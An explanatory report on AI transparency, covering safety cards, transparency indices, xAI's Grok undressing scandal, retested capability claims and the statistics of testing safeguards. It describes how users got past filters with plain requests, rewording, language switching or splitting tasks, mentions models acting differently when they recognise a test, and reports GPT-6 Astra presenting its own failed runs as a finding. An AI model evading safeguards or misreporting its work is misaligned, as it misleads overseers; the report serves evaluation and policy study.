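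They propose linking the three documents. A "safety card" would list the models and data that influenced the new model, how its developers trained it to behave, and how it fails under realistic attempts at misuse. Developers would write their use policies from a common template. An adapted version of the Apache licence would include the policy as an annex and replace the usual copyright notice with the model card, so that every copy includes the rules and the warnings. Sites such as Hugging Face could make users acknowledge the safety information before downloading and remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

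This would help a company that wants to obey the rules but currently may never see them. It would do much less to stop a fraudster, who will ignore a licence as readily as a policy. Enforcement is also doubtful, since Chae and colleagues think copyright may not protect a model's weights, and an upstream developer usually can't see what people do with its model. The safety card is the most valuable part of the proposal because it is useful even if no court enforces the licence. For example, Siskin's developer could document where its training data came from before the legal questions are settled.

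### Whether the scores reward length over truth

Graders of published documents can see whether a company answered a question, but usually not whether the answer is true. Suppose Linnet's provider reports that its safeguards stopped 60 per cent of scam requests in a demanding test, while a competitor reports 99 per cent after trying only requests that contain the word "scam". Both companies earn the point for disclosing how well their mitigations work, so a customer cannot tell from the scores which model is safer.

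The answers have also grown longer. Wan and colleagues say this is largely because they asked companies for self-contained answers. They also supplied examples, whose format IBM followed almost everywhere. For its risk tests, IBM gave seven scores on a scale where higher is better, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal data. The scores are for Granite 3.0, although the Index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship, and a bank cannot tell from them how many usable scam e-mails the model would write. A reviewer in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) similarly complained that other developers' model cards usually lack any reasoning "explicitly linking a given evaluation or experimental procedure to the risk".

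A model can earn a high total score even if its provider discloses nothing about an entire subject. According to Fortune (2023), Hugging Face's BLOOMZ came second in the first edition of the Index with 53 points but scored 0 per cent on both risks and mitigations.

The Index's team has answered part of this objection by making the questions harder. A company could once earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but it must now list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The longer answers also address the questions more directly than before. Most importantly, some indicators require code and prompts that an outsider could use to expose a false result. Very few companies earned those points, so the Index does distinguish claims that others can check from those they cannot.

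*Silent Updates* (2026) warns that a low score on its scorecard reflects missing public disclosure and is "not evidence of misconduct". By the same reasoning, a high score is not evidence of good conduct, so the totals are a poor basis for ranking companies by trustworthiness. This objection is much weaker against the individual indicators, because any reader can verify that a company has not reported whether its safeguards work.

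Length can also be a burden. Chae and colleagues accept that long compulsory notices, such as privacy policies, often fail to inform consumers and can crowd out more useful facts. They argue that people who build on open models have more technical knowledge than the average consumer, but still advise against filling a card with every possible item.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, would first ask who needs the information and for what decision. Their example is Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report of September 2026, which describes misuse the company disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments and security teams can use such cases to recognise similar ones. In the Index, a company could earn one point for disclosing incidents of misuse, the same as for keeping a log of changes to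 its model. Weighting disclosures equally makes an index simple but a poor guide to what a company should write next.

### Selective reporting and safety publicity

A company can be selective even if everything it publishes is true. Twelve companies published capability results and four published risk results, which is what one would expect if many of them published mainly what helps sales. Chae and colleagues also discuss "safetywashing", in which a company appears safe because it discloses a lot or meets formal measures that do little to make its model safer. An index can encourage this by giving companies a score to advertise.

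Their first reply is that selective disclosure becomes harder when a company's model card, use policy and licence must agree. This is not very convincing, because the company writes all three and can leave the same weakness out of each. Their second reply is to recommend independent audits, checks by the sites that host models, and tests run by users. This is stronger because it relies on people outside the company.

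A fixed list of questions also limits what companies can hide, because they do not choose the questions. Anthropic stated that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 33, and Google did so for 30, sometimes with specific reasons that readers can judge, such as the risk of revealing trade secrets. Some of the missing information may exist in confidential files, since Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information privately.

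A list of questions cannot stop a provider from choosing which results to report in its answers. If Linnet's provider tests its safeguards in ten ways and publishes the four best results, it earns the same point as a provider that publishes all ten. The EU addresses this by requiring providers to include every result relevant to systemic risk in a Model Report, but only the AI Office receives that report.

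## Grok's image editing and a misuse that the rules of use forbade

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which Grok's account then posted publicly. Grok's developer, xAI, also owns X. xAI's rules already forbade users to make pornographic likenesses of people or to sexualise children, but the model card it had published six weeks earlier did not mention photo editing.

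### What xAI had declared

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in effect from 2 January 2025, barred "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", violating someone's privacy, and sexualising or exploiting children. It did not mention removing clothes from a photograph. A user who asked for a bikini could argue that the result was not pornography. That excuse is much weaker for a child, and Bloomberg Law reported in *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) that the images of minors apparently broke the policy.

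xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. It did publish a *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on 17 November. According to the card, xAI trained the model to refuse requests with "a clear intent to violate the law" and added filters for several subjects, including child sexual abuse material. The card gives failure rates for the biology and chemistry filters but none for the filter on child abuse. "Put her in a bikini" shows no clear intent to break a law, so a model could follow this refusal policy and still make the picture.

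xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company says complies with California's SB 53, was last updated on 30 December. Its heightened safeguards are for mass violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks. xAI also writes that it monitors public interaction with Grok on X and responds rapidly to risks "such as the kind contemplated herein". Read literally, that promise covers only the risks in the framework. But the requests to undress people were appearing in the very place xAI said it was watching.

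xAI had meanwhile marketed its image tool partly on permissiveness. In August 2025 it launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode for adult content. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) described a generator that lacked many guardrails and "actively celebrates their omission".

### Fourteen times as many images in nine days

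*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that users' requests for the Grok account to undress people became more frequent during December. By the end of the month, the account had posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16. The chatbot generated the apology, so it does not show what xAI's staff knew.

On 29 December X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to the news report *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of the *New York Times* found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days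 after.

Several researchers estimated how many of these images were sexual. Bouchaud (2026) published the first large analysis, *Grok Unleashed*, for AI Forensics. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) includes an hourly count by Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced the highest total, which The Decoder details in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

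| Who counted | Period | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53 per cent of 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing | Google's Gemini sorted the images, and a manual check of 100 confirmed the shares |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour | Analysis of images posted by the Grok account |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41 per cent of 4.4 million | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and reporters checked a selection |
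| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children, or 65 per cent of 4.6 million | AI-assisted sorting of 20,000 random images, scaled up to the total |

The two totals differ partly because the newspaper counted only women and used a conservative method, while the Center counted everyone and covered two more days. The Center also counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, which would include Musk's own bikini picture.

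None of the four counts measured consent. The best evidence on consent comes from Bouchaud's separate sample of 50,000 messages to Grok. About 95 per cent were replies to other posts, and in 97.5 per cent of those replies the person asking had not written the original post. These figures include ordinary questions as well as image requests, but they are consistent with the victims' accounts of strangers altering their photographs.

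The number of images of children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated more than 23,000 overall, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. In a sample of the same size, Bouchaud found only 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing among those that Gemini had judged to show someone aged 18 or under. The two studies covered different periods and used different definitions, and age is hard for both people and software to judge from a generated picture.

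### Restrictions that left the app alone

On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. It objected that X had "monetized the restriction" instead of removing the function. The number of images still fell sharply. About a week later, X announced that nobody could use the account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

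By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. X also said it would block such images where they are illegal (SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026)). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), users in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make swimwear images of real people on the morning of 15 January.

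A drop in the number of such images on X may only mean that fewer people are asking for them, so a fixed set of requests is a better test of a safeguard. After the restrictions, nine Reuters reporters ran such a test. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues and asked for sexual or degrading edits, sometimes warning that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Grok complied in most cases at first and less often in a second round days later, according to Benzinga. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests.

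xAI's later documents filled only part of the gap. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, lists intended uses and mentions that Grok can generate images through Grok Imagine. It reports that the model complied with practically no harmful requests in chat and with 1 or 2 per cent when users tried to get round its training. But it gives no result for editing photographs, even though that was the failure that had made headlines three months earlier. A customer who read only the card would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

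The use policy did improve. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), on xAI's website since 14 August, explicitly forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons". The company also lets people without an account report intimate images of themselves (xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content*). This helps victims who find the images, but only after someone has made them.

### The regulators

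Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *Ofcom investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok AI sexual deepfakes*). Ofcom was also considering whether xAI, as the provider of Grok, had broken the Online Safety Act. In February it published *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), which set out its next steps and the limits on how the act applies to AI chatbots.

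The EU had a similar difficulty. Its Digital Services Act requires X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. On 8 January the Commission extended an order requiring X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. But according to AI Forensics, the act did not cover Grok's own website and apps in January, so xAI could restrict image editing on X and leave it available there. The group asked the AI Office to investigate whether xAI had kept its commitments under the Code of Practice.

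In California, Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January into whether the images violated state law. SB 53's rules on risk reporting would have been little help to him because they concern catastrophes. In March, plaintiffs filed a class action against xAI in a federal court in California (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*).

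French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that India ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance, fix any shortcomings and report back. Of these measures, India's order came closest to making the company declare how it handled this misuse, though only after the harm was done.

### What a careful provider would have foreseen

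The AI Act counts misuse as reasonably foreseeable if ordinary human behaviour may lead to it. Much was already known about this kind of behaviour before December 2025:

- MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.
- The United States had passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 to deal with such images.
- In August 2025, *xAI’s new Grok image and video generator has a ‘spicy’ mode*, a TechCrunch article, raised the question of whether the tool would undress photographs of real women.
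- The safety chapter of the EU's Code, which xAI had signed, names non-consensual intimate images in its list of risks to consider.
- X already used digital fingerprints from StopNCII.org to block known intimate images.

xAI therefore can't plausibly say that nobody could have expected people to try this. The scale was harder to predict. Earlier undressing tools were harder to use and had no big social network behind them, as Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate told the *New York Times*. But xAI knew that Grok was built into X and posted its pictures publicly. The refusals by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama suggest that a safeguard was feasible, although their makers may have strengthened it after watching Grok's troubles.

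Suppose Linnet's provider is about to add photo editing. Under foreseeable misuse, it could write: "Users will upload photographs of people they know and ask Linnet to undress them, often in mild words such as 'put her in a bikini'. Some photographs will show children." Under mitigation, it could write: "Linnet refuses to make real people's clothing more revealing. It failed to refuse 14 of 2,000 test requests in twelve languages, mostly when users asked in several small steps."

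The first entry would take a few minutes to write. The second is more useful because the provider must run the test to get the number, and a test of plain requests would have exposed Grok's weakness before launch. None of the public documents discussed so far had to contain either entry. The EU's documentation form requires only a use policy, and xAI had not signed the chapter that contains the form. A Model Report might have covered the risk, but it is confidential, so the women in the photographs could not have read it.

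### Endless lists and responsible users

xAI's framework contains part of the case against such entries. With so many applications, the company writes, it is "difficult to comprehensively anticipate" everything the public might do with a model.

The other part concerns blame. The user picks the victim, knows whether she agreed, and breaks a rule he has accepted. The provider sees only a photograph and a request, which might come from a swimwear shop editing a picture of its own fashion model. People have long misused photo editors in the same way, and few would hold the software company responsible. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms also make users responsible for what they generate.

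These users did wrong and should face consequences, but the argument about blame is much less convincing as a reason to excuse the provider. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 people, and no police force can pursue that many offenders across dozens of countries. Someone who misuses a photo editor also has to edit the image and publish it himself, whereas Grok did both on request, from an account that xAI controlled.

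Musk also attributed some unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of prompts, which he said the company would fix at once. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, which weakens this defence because users did not need skill to defeat a safeguard.

xAI could have included this misuse in even a very short list. When Bouchaud charted the words in requests for images, "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most prominent. An employee who read one afternoon's requests would have listed undressing people first.

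### A ban that depends on safeguards

In March 2026, the European Parliament proposed banning "nudifier" systems, except those with effective safety measures (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The final text of the ban is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendments that also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

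A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and reliably prevent such material, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

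The regulation's introductory text lists measures that could count as adequate, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abusive accounts. It also lists restrictions on use, but a provider can hardly rely on them alone, because adequate measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. xAI had a rule against pornographic likenesses, but under the ban a provider in its position would also need evidence that its model refuses to produce them.

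The ban therefore gives providers a strong reason to do testing that the disclosure rules do not clearly require, but providers need not publish the results. Testing for child abuse material raises a legal problem, since a tester who gets a model to produce it may have committed a crime. Under the regulation, the ban should not prevent such tests where national law provides a defence.

The ban covers only images that show genitals, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts or sexually explicit activity, so it leaves out partly nude images that reveal none of these. Many of the bikini pictures of adults that Grok produced in January would probably still be lawful under it. AI Forensics had warned that month against definitions this narrow, because a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, or of a Muslim woman without her hijab, can also do harm. But a broader ban would have been harder to apply,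 because it would also have covered harmless edits of holiday photographs.

The ban on use applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of that term excludes people acting privately. The ban therefore probably does not cover a teenager at home who edits a photograph to undress a classmate, and prosecutors would have to rely on national criminal law. The EU has put the main burden on the provider, which is nearly the opposite of Musk's position.

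The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). For a large company, that is more than twice the maximum for neglecting to document a model. Enforcement may be uneven at first. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). The lack of national frameworks probably matters more for small undressing apps than for Grok, because the AI Office supervises systems built by the same company as the underlying model.

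*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises legislators for rushing the ban through an amending law when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. The slower route might have produced a better definition. But even the rushed ban took effect eleven months after the flood of images, and it covers only the misuse that had already caused a scandal. For the next misuse, regulators will again depend on what providers foresee and are willing to write down.

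## Capability claims that outsiders tested again

Anyone with access to a model can rerun a capability test, so capabilities are the easiest part of a declaration to check. In 2025 outsiders retested two prominent claims, one by Meta and one by OpenAI, and got much lower scores. Both companies had published genuine scores, but for versions of their models that customers could not use.

### Llama 4's place on a leaderboard

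When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it promoted one of them, Maverick, with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means that people prefer the leader's answer about 64 per cent of the time. The score came from "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The version that anyone could download ranked 32nd once LMArena had added it, according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

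Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. People who compare two chatbots briefly evidently like such answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that it was changing its rules and that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters.

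A gap like this can arise without anyone planning to deceive. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a developer typically ends up with several variants of a model, each better at different tasks, and may pick the one with a clear lead on a leaderboard. Submitting several variants and keeping the best result inflates the score, because ratings depend partly on chance. In the paper's experiment, even two identical copies of a model received different ratings. If chance typically moves a rating by 10 points, the highest of ten ratings for identical copies will be about 15 points too high on average.

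Meta's announcement did contain the word "experimental", and the company denied artificially boosting its results. But Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that Meta had "fudged" them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). Whatever Meta's motive, a company choosing a model in April 2025 needed the rating of the version it could download, and Meta had advertised the rating of the experimental version.

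### o3 and the mathematics test

In December 2024 OpenAI said its o3 model had scored just over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems created by the research organisation Epoch AI. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI tested the released model and published a score of about 10 per cent on 18 April.

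GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), an anonymous blog post, relays Epoch AI's explanation that OpenAI's score may have been higher because it used better supporting software, gave the model more computing time per problem, or used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. If the later set included the earlier one, the different problems cannot explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems and a tenth of 290 is only 29, so the released model would have solved fewer problems from a larger set.

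*OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, which matched what Epoch AI later found. The 25% score came from what OpenAI called "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model work on each problem for much longer. It fairly showed how far the technology could go, but most people thought it described the coming product.

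The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested both versions of o3 and provides better evidence on the model itself. According to its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December preview scored 76 per cent with limited computing and 88 per cent without the limit. The released version scored 41 per cent on its low setting and 53 per cent on medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not buy as much computing per question as the preview had used. OpenAI also said that it had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the benchmark's dataset.

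When ARC Prize tested o3 on the high setting, the model returned only 37 of 100 answers before failing or timing out. Of those answers, 82 per cent were right, but counting every missing answer as wrong would have given a score of about 30 per cent. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the model tended to answer the easier puzzles first. A provider with the same data could truthfully have claimed a score of 82 per cent on completed tasks.

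Epoch AI was not entirely independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was reserving for independent tests. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. This does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but a customer could not have ruled that out from the headline score. Reserving the 50 solutions was a sensible remedy.

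### Scores that moved within a day

Companies still have a lot of freedom in how they measure the same model. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent for the model. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure fell to 2 per cent the same afternoon, then returned to 4.2 per cent by the next day. The mathematics score that OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8 per cent to 78 per cent and then to 83 per cent.

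OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. A fall of nearly ten points is larger than that variation. But some of the corrections made competitors look better, and Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are not unusual. He would like companies to state what they changed whenever they revise a score.

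Readers also need to know how many questions a test contained. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford complained that the system card did not give this number for the hallucination test. With 500 questions, the sampling error around a rate of 4.2 per cent is nearly two points either way, so chance could almost explain a fall to 2 per cent. With 10,000 questions, the error is about 0.4 points, and the same fall would need another explanation.

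The largest gap came from the harness, the set of tools a model can use during a test. On the newer puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation measured 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with a particularly powerful harness and 63 per cent with the standard one. Both scores are correct, but a customer with only the standard tools should expect a result closer to 63 per cent.

### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

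A score can be accurate, current and taken from the released model, and still describe the model poorly. In November 2026 Epoch AI found GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It also gave six models tasks from its own work, and staff graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, and no model met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

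The percentages are the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfied. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain why 65 per cent is still a failed task in *We tried to automate Epoch*, a summary of an earlier round. In one experiment, the older GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer would have to find that mistake before using the rest of the report, and finding it might take longer than redoing the experiment.

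Benchmarks tend to miss this kind of error. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that a computer can grade easily, that their designers often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than models from people, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. A mathematics problem comes with a complete question and one right answer, but at work somebody has to find out what the question is. The models did worse at tasks that required judgment. Linnet could likewise score 95 per cent on multiple-choice law questions and still invent a ruling when a paralegal asks it for a precedent.

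Epoch AI's grades are not a true ranking of the two models either. The tasks come from one research organisation, which removes a task once a model can do it, as it did with basic charts, so the average covers work that models still fail. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they found it weak at software engineering. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. After reading these results, a chip designer and a research institute could reasonably choose different models, and both would learn more from trying twenty of their own tasks than from the index.

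### Most scores come from a single source

Cases like Llama 4 and o3 are well known because somebody ran the test again, which is rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold about half the time.

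An Evaluation Card is a record that software assembles from public sources. It traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark, the scoring rule and whoever reported the score. For example, in the claim that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH", the figure is its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The card also flags missing settings and disagreements between sources. A purchasing manager at the firm with the hiring tool could use one to see that only Linnet's provider had measured Linnet's accuracy on CVs.

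The cards can only include what somebody has published. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the maximum length of an answer. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the developers had given none of these settings and the outsiders had given 16.6 per cent. A developer must have had these settings to run the test, and publishing them would take very little effort and would rarely help a criminal.

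### What a test can prove

Some claims are much easier to verify than others, more because of their logic than the tester's skill.

| Claim about Linnet | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Linnet can find an unknown flaw in a web server. | One genuine success | Nothing, although many failures make it doubtful |
| Linnet cannot find such a flaw. | Nothing, although many failures support it | One genuine success |
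| Linnet sometimes invents court rulings. | One invented ruling | Nothing, although many correct answers make it doubtful |
| Linnet refuses at least 99.9 per cent of a defined set of scam requests. | Testing the whole set, or a large random sample at a stated level of confidence | Enough failures in the same test |
| Nobody can get round Linnet's filter. | Nothing | One successful attack |

A success proves that a model has a capability only if the model did not find the answer in its training data and the tester did not help too much. Even then, it does not show how often the model succeeds. A model that found one flaw in a thousand attempts can find flaws, but a security firm deciding whether to buy it also needs the success rate.

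Failures are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have used the wrong tools, stopped too early or run into a refusal. A tester who ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with only the standard harness might have concluded that more than a third of the puzzles were beyond its ability. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

A careful provider could therefore write that four specialists spent six weeks trying to get Linnet, with its safeguards off, to help with a cyberattack on a hospital and failed, and describe the tools they used. A regulator could then see how hard people have tried. The provider would not write that Linnet "cannot help" with such an attack, because a fifth specialist might succeed.

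### How far a clean test goes

Safeguards allow a more exact statement, at least under favourable conditions. Suppose that Linnet's filter lets through an unknown share *p* of scam requests. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the failure rate at which a perfectly clean run would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

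(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95 per cent.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. This is the highest rate that the test has not excluded, and the true rate may be far lower. If fraudsters send Linnet ten million scam requests a year, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would give them 10,000 usable e-mails. To bring the limit down to ten e-mails a year, the provider would need three million trials without a failure. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent, or roughly 16,000 e-mails a year.

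The rule requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the requests that the filter will meet later. The trials in test sets are often not independent. If a tester writes 30 scam requests and sends each one 100 times, there are 3,000 trials but perhaps only 30 different chances for the filter to fail. If the filter treats every repetition of a request the same way, the limit is about 10 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

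Attackers deliberately break the second condition. A customer's request for a letter is roughly a random draw, but a fraudster who is refused will reword the request, switch to Estonian or split the task into harmless-looking steps to find a version on which the filter fails. When he finds one, he can send it a thousand times and sell it to other fraudsters. A filter that failed on 0.1 per cent of the tester's requests can then fail on close to 100 per cent of his.

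The 3/*n* rule is therefore useful for accidents, such as Linnet giving a drug dose to a patient who asks in ordinary words, provided that the test questions resemble what patients ask. For deliberate attacks, a better measure is the effort needed to get past the safeguards. A bank would learn more from "Two experienced testers needed 40 hours to get the first scam e-mail past the filter" than from a refusal rate of 99.9 per cent, though the number of hours will fall as soon as somebody publishes the method.

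### Five ways of checking

No single method can settle every kind of claim, and the cheapest ones are good mainly for claims about capabilities.

| Method | What it can establish | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning public tests | Whether the released model reaches the advertised score | The model may have seen the questions, and the settings are often missing |
| Deeper access for independent evaluators | What the model can do without safeguards, and how well each safeguard works | Secrecy, security and the time of skilled staff |
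| Flaw reports from outsiders | That a particular fault exists | Researchers may fear legal action, and the reports do not give a failure rate |
| Audits of records and procedures | Whether a test took place and whether the provider reported every result | Auditors need standards and independence |
| Cryptographic or hardware proof | That a stated test ran on a stated model | Cost, and a bad test remains a bad test |

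Rerunning a test can be cheap. ARC Prize reports that o3 on its medium setting cost $2.52 per puzzle, or about $300 for one pass through the 120 puzzles of the harder set. OpenAI supplied credits for the extra testing, which helped ARC Prize but also left it partly reliant on the company it was checking. Grading real work by hand takes far more staff time. Public tests also become less useful over time because their questions end up in training data.

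Evaluators need more than the public product to test claims about what a model cannot do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. At the lowest level, evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the safeguards off. At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and receive substantial information about how the company built and tested it. At the highest level, they can inspect the whole model and retrain it. Retraining can bring out abilities that no prompt would reveal, so evaluators with this access should be the least likely to wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability.

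The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying a level. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the level to the stakes, so that a minor update would need only simple access and a model with a step change in its abilities would need full access. They note that two evaluators, Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is hardly enough time to retrain a model and attack it properly.

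Companies have good reasons to hesitate before giving outside evaluators more access. An evaluator who sees the model's probabilities may be able to infer details of its design, and one who works for several companies could carry ideas between them. A version without safeguards could also help an evaluator commit a crime. Charnock and colleagues think that existing methods can probably deal with these risks. For example, evaluators could run their experiments through an interface that hides the model's parameters, use accounts that expire, or read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Other industries already do such things for their auditors. These measures still take staff time away from the next release, which puts companies that volunteer for them at a disadvantage.

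Anyone who uses a model can find a fault in it, and users far outnumber evaluators. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, programmes in which providers accept reports on a broad range of faults and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and better ways to pass reports on to other companies. Other companies need these reports because models often share weaknesses. If a trick with Estonian proverbs gets past Linnet's filter, it may well work on a competitor's. But people report what they happen to notice, so a provider that has received no reports has learned little about how safe its model is, especially if its reporting form is hard to find.

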